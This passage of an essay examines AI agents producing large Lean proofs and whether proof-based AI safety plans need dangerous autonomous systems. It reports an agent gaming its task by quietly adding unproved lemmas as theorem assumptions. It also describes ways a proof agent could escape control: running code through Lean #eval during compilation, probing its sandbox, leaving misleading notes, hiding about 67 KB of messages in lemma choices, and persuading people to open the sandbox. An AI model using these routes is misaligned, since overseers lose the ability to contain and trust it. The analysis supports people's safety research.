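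The plan also came from an AI model, Google's Gemini DeepThink, which wrote the proof in a five-turn conversation. Ilin checked it by hand. Claude Code then wrote the Lean code and sent difficult lemmas to Aristotle, which proved 111 and showed that 28 others were false. Ilin sent 229 prompts and spent about 50 hours supervising. Much of the agent's persistence came from a script on a ten-minute timer, which put it through 122 cycles of criticism, planning and proving. On average, the agents took about 77 turns for each prompt or automatic cycle.

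Ilin's most important job was to stop the agent from weakening the theorem. When Claude Code couldn't prove a lemma, it often added the lemma to the theorem's assumptions. Four days into the project, the main theorem had 42 assumptions. The finished version has 12, and a separate proof shows that they can all be true at once. A person who only wrote the initial plan would not have caught the added assumptions.

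The other project formalized Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result in algebraic geometry. It took 35 days and about $15,000 at list prices to produce 5,061 lines, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research*, the page for the repository that contains both projects. The theorem's statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, but the proof required new ones. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), Jana and colleagues summarize an expert's review, which found that the repairs to individual proofs were good but the definitions and interfaces were poor. The review suggests that human planning is most useful for choosing definitions that many later proofs will depend on.

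*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) also identifies detailed blueprints and careful interfaces as the decisive human contribution. By contrast, having the textbook's proof made little difference in AutoformBench. At a lower effort setting, Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the proof and 200 without it. The textbook sometimes led the agent to an argument that was awkward in Lean. The models probably knew most of the mathematics already, and the tasks were small. But LeanMarathon's Refiner went badly wrong when it was repairing a proof from a new paper and couldn't read the source.

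A plan can also hinder agents. The Numina Fuse team used its system for much of a formalization of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. At first, people reviewed the blueprint and the statements as agents worked. By late August, the team found unmonitored agents more effective, so one researcher switched from Fuse to directing Claude Code with newly released models. In 12 days, the agents wrote up to 288,000 new lines, at two to five times the daily rate of a Fuse session on other problems. The team now regards a separate blueprint as a bottleneck because someone has to keep it up to date and it restricts how agents divide the work.

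Supervision still helped. People had written most of the definitions and main statements by then, and they had found several errors that agents had missed in statements. The newer agents found one error that people had missed, a condition that no collection of objects could satisfy.

### Necessary, cheaper or incidental

The evidence bears on three different claims about autonomy and formal proof.

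#### Autonomy is necessary

The best formal reasoning doesn't seem to depend on long-horizon autonomy in any single agent. LeanMarathon and RepoProver produced long developments from sessions of roughly 50 to 100 steps, and the strongest model on AutoformBench needed the fewest turns on tasks that every model solved. Large projects do seem to require someone to revise the plan as proofs fail. In LeanMarathon the agents did this, and in the plasma project a person did much of it. People planned the proofs of the Kepler conjecture and seL4 without any AI agents, so the work doesn't strictly require autonomous AI. But no group of people has directed a project close to the size and speed of the Fermat proof, which produced 30,000 theorems in eleven days. I think the system as a whole does need long-horizon autonomy to work at that scale and pace.

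#### Autonomy is cheaper

This claim has the best support. LeanMarathon's largest run cost $624, while Ilin's first project needed 50 hours of a mathematician's attention as well as the computing. The projects differ in too many ways for an exact ratio, but people can't supervise code line by line at the rate agents now produce it. Long attempts can also cost less than repeated short ones, as h1's results on the Erdős problems show. The saving is smaller if people later have to clean up the definitions.

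#### Autonomy comes with the best models

Companies train general models to do long programming tasks, so the models that are best at proofs may be autonomous for commercial rather than mathematical reasons. AutoformBench fits this account, since all nine of its models are general ones and their scores varied far more than those of two harnesses around the same model. Specialized models have lagged. AIProver's trained model reached 36.7% on its own in four attempts, below Claude Code's 41.9%. On a set of hard algebra problems, a cheap general model in h1 solved 43 of 100, while the Lean specialist Leanstral 1.5 solved 34. But nobody has published a specialist trained with close to the compute used for a frontier model, so the claim remains plausible and largely untested.

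### An experiment that would separate them

The Fermat graph is a good starting point because its 29,511 cards form a complete and successful plan. Researchers could remove the proofs from a random sample of cards and let agents assume the cards below each one. One group of agents would work in sessions of up to 30 turns, another in sessions of up to 300, and a third with no limit on session length, all with the same total budget. The researchers should use models whose training ended before Anthropic published the proof. If the 30-turn group proves nearly as many cards as the others, long sessions add little once a plan exists.

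The researchers would still have to test who can make the plan. They would need a new paper of the kind LeanMarathon formalized, with the target statements fixed in advance. One group of agents would get a detailed plan from experts, another would write its own plan and have to keep it, and a third would be free to revise its plan. The researchers would count the experts' hours as part of the cost. They would run every group with both a general model and a specialist of similar size, trained on proofs with a similar amount of computing.

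If autonomy is necessary, the agents with fixed plans should stall even with a much larger budget. If autonomy only saves resources, they should finish but use more in total. If the best models merely happen to be autonomous, the specialist should do as well as the general model when both have the experts' plan. LeanMarathon's record suggests that agents would do well with short sessions but not with fixed plans, since its agents had to reopen the hardest lemma ten times before they found a version they could prove.

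## What this autonomy means for safety plans built on proofs

Under the plan that Dalrymple and colleagues set out for guaranteed-safe AI, people trust a checked proof instead of the AI that wrote it. But if only a highly autonomous AI can write the proof, the plan may depend on the kind of system it is supposed to make safe. The objection goes like this:

1. A proof that an advanced AI system is safe will be very large.
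2. Only agents with long-horizon autonomy can write proofs that large.
3. That autonomy is dangerous in itself.
4. So the plan needs a dangerous system before it can make anything safe.

The logic is sound, so a defender of the plan has to reject or weaken at least one of the three premises.

### How large the proofs would be

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple used to direct. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann plans for proofs that could be several orders of magnitude larger than any before. Agents have already achieved much of that increase. Claude's proofs about software libraries, published five months later, total 900 times as many lines as the seL4 proof.

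Ammann, who now directs the programme, wants to model systems such as power grids and medical devices, which combine software with physical processes, random events and sometimes a neural network. A specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

A proof about a physical system can still be short. Ammann's programme relies heavily on certificates, which are mathematical objects that may be hard to find but are much easier to check. Take a heating controller that has to keep a room below 25°C. Every minute it moves the temperature halfway back to 20°C, and then drafts and sunlight change it by at most 1 degree. If the temperature is within 2 degrees of 20 now, then a minute later it is at most

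½ × 2 + 1 = 2

degrees away. A room that starts between 18 and 22 degrees therefore stays in that range forever. The range is the certificate. It does the same job as a loop invariant, and one line of arithmetic covers any length of time.

If the controller is a neural network, people may be unable to find a certificate by hand, but they can train a second network to produce one. Someone then has to check the certificate for every possible state, for example by dividing the states into small boxes and checking each box. With ten intervals for each measured quantity, a system with six quantities has a million boxes. The full proof would be enormous, but a simple program could write it, so a large proof doesn't necessarily require an agent that plans.

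Andrew Dickson, a skeptic of guaranteed-safe AI, raised a different worry in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof is only as good as its model of the world, and that nobody has sufficiently accurate models or measurements for the threats that matter most. The heating example has this problem too. Suppose hot air from outside adds 3 degrees a minute instead of 1. Starting from 20, the temperature rises to 23, then 24.5, then 25.25. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover disturbances this large.

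A more cautious model could allow for 3 degrees, but then this controller could not be proved safe, because it can fail. As a partial remedy, Ammann's thesis proposes adding a monitor that compares observations with the model and a backup controller that takes over when they disagree. In the example, the monitor would detect after one minute that the temperature had left the model's range, two minutes before it passed 25 degrees. The backup needs its own proof, with assumptions that still hold when the main model has failed. Switching off the heating might not be enough if hot air keeps coming in.

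Dickson's objection is a serious reason to doubt what a proof could guarantee about an AI system acting among people. But it would apply even if the AI that wrote the proof were harmless, so it doesn't support the argument that the plan is circular.

### Which AI ARIA expects to write the proofs

ARIA originally set aside £18 million to fund a specialist team to develop AI for this work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview, Dalrymple explains why the agency cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ARIA would probably select no team, because general models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA spent the money on tools for those models instead.

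The 2026 thesis therefore expects "fleets of AI agents" to write the proofs. Cancelling the competition was a sensible use of ARIA's limited budget, but it isn't evidence that a specialist couldn't do the job, and ARIA gave up a chance to find out. The projects so far suggest that large proofs require long-horizon autonomy in the system as a whole, though not in any single agent.

Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use ARIA's open-source tools to train their next models. A proof has to cover every case, so it is harder for a model to cheat on than software tests. Training this way could make models more honest programmers and also better at long technical projects, which is the ability the objection is about.

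According to Ammann, agents can help with proofs without anyone trusting them blindly, but how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. ARIA's programme therefore keeps checking whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Why evaluators and laboratories track autonomy

People have far fewer chances to notice that something is wrong when an agent works alone for days than when it needs help every few minutes. An agent that is good at recovering from errors may also treat a refused permission as one more obstacle to get around.

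METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures part of this ability with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method used for its earlier set of tasks. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people attempt most of them, and METR takes an average of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that can be written as

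chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. If *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, for example, the chance is 80% for tasks that take a person ten hours.

METR published new figures on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about one hour. Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

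The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. It also found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate, a change of that size is only about four months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard. In data on 228 tasks, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

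The figures for real research tasks inside AI companies are far lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. According to Faisal, Naam estimated that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Proof writing is much closer to METR's tasks than to this work, because Lean checks clearly whether a proof is correct. Failed attempts also do unusually little harm. If an agent proves a lemma only half the time, Lean's kernel rejects the bad attempts, and the main loss is computing time.

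METR also tested models' judgment by asking them to design evaluations it could use in its own research. Its staff found none of the evaluations good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5's came close. Choosing a specification is a similar task. If the result carries over, models are better at writing proofs, which people want to delegate to them, than at choosing the specification, where an undetected mistake does the most harm.

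#### A time horizon is not a running time

METR warns that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. It wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many agents could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

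The Fermat run contained both kinds of work. Once a card and the statements it relied on existed, an agent could prove the card without knowing much about the rest. Deciding which cards to create, and what to do when one turned out to be false, was more like the debugging task. Therefore, neither the eleven days nor the number of cards can be converted into a time horizon.

#### What the laboratories' frameworks measure

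AI companies publish frameworks that commit them to extra precautions when their models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The best models are now well past that checkpoint. The greater concern is automated AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors leaves people less time to check whether those successors are safe.

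The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement as a main category of risk and lists long-range autonomy among the areas that need more research. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement is to cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at how close one company is to such a threshold. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI probably accounts for most of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded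 from the report that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. A twofold speedup would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold, so companies could disagree about whether the same facts call for action.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

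These thresholds depend on what a model can do, whatever its current task. Proving theorems about elliptic curves doesn't speed up AI research, but a model that can plan a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can probably also plan a long software project, and much of AI research consists of software projects.

### An agent that can only deliver proofs

To do harm, an AI system needs a way to affect the world as well as the ability, and proof agents need very little access to the world. They don't need email, money or other people's computers. An agent can work in an isolated repository from which people take only a proof that independent kernels have checked against a statement people chose. The kernels reject wrong proofs, so a theorem whose proof passes is true regardless of the agent's honesty or goals.

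This is the main reply to the claim that autonomy is dangerous in itself, and it is a good one for pure mathematics. RepoProver's restrictions on networks and shell commands came fairly close to this arrangement, and its agents still formalized a textbook. But the reply holds only if the agents are actually confined, and the kernel does not confine them.

#### Compiling is running code

A Lean file can contain commands that run while Lean compiles it. This one writes a file to the disk:

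```lean
#eval IO.FS.writeFile "note.txt" "hello"
```

A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, without affecting any theorem or its list of axioms. An agent that can compile Lean can therefore run programs even if its harness gives it no shell. The sandbox has to enclose the compiler too, as Buzzard's did when he compiled the Fermat proof.

The model usually runs outside the sandbox, on a company's servers, and receives the results of each tool call over a network connection. The sandbox limits which files and machines the tools can reach, so people have to allow this one connection and block the rest.

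#### A valid proof is not a record of what happened

While looking for a proof, an agent could test the sandbox for weaknesses, leave misleading notes for later agents or spend computing time on something else. The kernel would still accept the finished proof. Anthropic's recheck established that the Fermat proof is valid, but it couldn't show what dozens of agents had done over eleven days.

Finding that out requires keeping logs and reading them. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 4.5 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 34 years to read them without a break. Other AI models would have to do most of the reading, so people would again be trusting a model's judgment instead of a kernel's check.

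#### What leaves the sandbox

A proof can also carry information unrelated to the theorem. The Fermat proof contains about 533,000 supporting lemmas. If an agent could write each one in either of two equivalent ways, its choices could encode 533,000 bits, or about 67 kilobytes, enough for a message of roughly 10,000 words to another AI system. This risk is theoretical, and people could remove it by checking the proof inside the sandbox and releasing only the result. But then nobody else could download the proof and check it, and that independent checking gave mathematicians confidence in the Riemann proof.

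Verified software has to leave the sandbox for people to use it, and it can then do anything its specification doesn't forbid. A compression program might return the right output for every input and also send each file to a stranger, and a proof about the output alone would still be valid. A safety plan that releases such software therefore depends on a complete specification as well as a good sandbox.

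#### The same model elsewhere

The general-purpose models that write the best proofs are also sold as coding agents, and customers give them shells, passwords and internet access. If autonomy makes a model dangerous in those jobs, sandboxing only the copies that write proofs doesn't reduce that danger.

A specialist trained only to write proofs would be easier to contain, since few people would have a reason to use it for anything else. ARIA gave up this advantage when it decided to rely on general models. But companies build those models to sell them, and would do so whether or not anyone wanted safety proofs. Using them to write proofs adds some risk, but probably much less than creating them did.

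### Designs that limit autonomy

People who build proof agents can restrict them in several ways, and each restriction costs something different.

#### Short sessions

A harness can stop every agent after a fixed number of steps. RepoProver and LeanMarathon show that large projects can still work under this limit. However, each new agent has to reread parts of the project to work out its state, and the limit cuts off some long attempts that would have succeeded.

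The restriction is weaker than it sounds. LeanMarathon's sessions averaged about 27 minutes, but METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so an agent may do work in one session that would take a person hours. The harness also passes the project from one session to the next, so the system can pursue a goal for weeks even though no single agent can.

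Still, short sessions have one clear advantage for safety, because an agent that is about to stop has to write down anything its successor will need. This puts the project's memory in files that people can inspect, edit or delete, instead of in one very long conversation.

#### No network

Proof agents lose little without internet access. Search tools helped least of the three components in AxProverBase, and an agent can search Mathlib on its own machine. Agents working on open problems lose more, because they may need to look up recent papers, as Claude did in its August work on the zeta function.

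OpenAI's agents had a stored copy of the internet for the Navier–Stokes problem. They could read old papers in it but couldn't use it to send anything out. This is a reasonable compromise, but a stored copy goes out of date, and if it includes security research, it can still help an agent attack its sandbox.

#### Plans that people hold

According to Patel and colleagues, Lea lets a mathematician edit a proof, refuse a tool call, rewrite part of the plan or change the strategy while the agents are working. Each sub-agent gets its own working folder, a limit on turns and a list of permitted tools. Lea also records whether a person or an agent made each change, so it is possible to measure afterwards who did what.

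Lea's tool for papers under development has a status called "audited" that no machine process can set. A mathematician grants it after reading the formal statement, and Lea removes it if the statement, the proof or any project file they depend on changes. This is a good defense against statement drift, because an agent can't change an approved definition unnoticed. However, the tool normally lets agents run without approval for each tool call, so control over the mathematics doesn't guarantee control over what agents do on the machine.

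This control takes human time. In the one case study that Patel and colleagues report, the mathematician sent 28 messages for one theorem. The Fermat agents proved about 30,300 theorems in a run that lasted 264 hours, and a person who spent one minute approving each statement would need 505 hours. People can control the plan for a project the size of Lea's, but on a project the size of Fermat's they could approve only the goal and the most important definitions. Patel and colleagues haven't compared Lea with more autonomous systems, so nobody knows how many more or fewer theorems Lea proves because of this control.

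#### AI that answers questions and does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more radical approach, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and take no actions. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

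For a long argument, the system would still need a proof assistant, even if it were nearly sure of each lemma. If it were 99.9% sure of each of 30,000 lemmas and its mistakes were independent, the chance that all the lemmas were true would be about one in ten trillion.

It would also need feedback, since models on AutoformBench solved very few tasks when they had to answer immediately without tools. If the model only answers questions, ordinary software would have to prompt it for the next lemma, send its answer to Lean, and return the error message in another prompt. This workflow is already agentic by the definition in Jiang and colleagues' survey.

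The proposal could still be useful. If Bengio and colleagues could build such a model, it would have no aims of its own, and people could read the loop around it, which might be a few hundred lines of code. But the combined system could work toward a goal for weeks. Its safety would depend on who chose the goal and on whether the model had really learned to answer questions without trying to influence what happened next. The second condition is hard to verify, and a Lean proof about the loop wouldn't establish it.

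### What proofs can do before the dangerous system exists

Some safety proofs can come early, although the objection treats them as a single product that arrives at the end. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann cites an older American military programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, one of which was a helicopter with people on board.

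Current agents can write such proofs, which can help contain later agents. A verified sandbox would strengthen the confinement that proof agents depend on, and Lean's verified kernels have already made it harder for a prover to cheat. This approach avoids circularity as long as each generation of agents can finish its proofs before the next one is too capable for the existing defenses. Time horizons are growing tenfold a year, so there may not be much time to do this. The proofs also cover only software and the hardware it runs on, so an agent could still persuade a person to open the sandbox.

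ARIA has moved in this direction. In its original 2024 thesis, it aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that enforces mathematical guarantees. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme focuses on making society more resilient. A funding call described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles with AI as a central tool.

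The circularity objection is weak against that programme, because a verified firewall is useful whether or not anybody can verify an advanced AI system. The objection is much stronger against the gatekeeper, which needs a model of everything the AI could seriously affect, a specification of acceptable effects and a new proof whenever the AI or its task changes. By the time companies want a gatekeeper, they will already have the AI it is supposed to control, and that AI may well be the best available option for writing the proofs.
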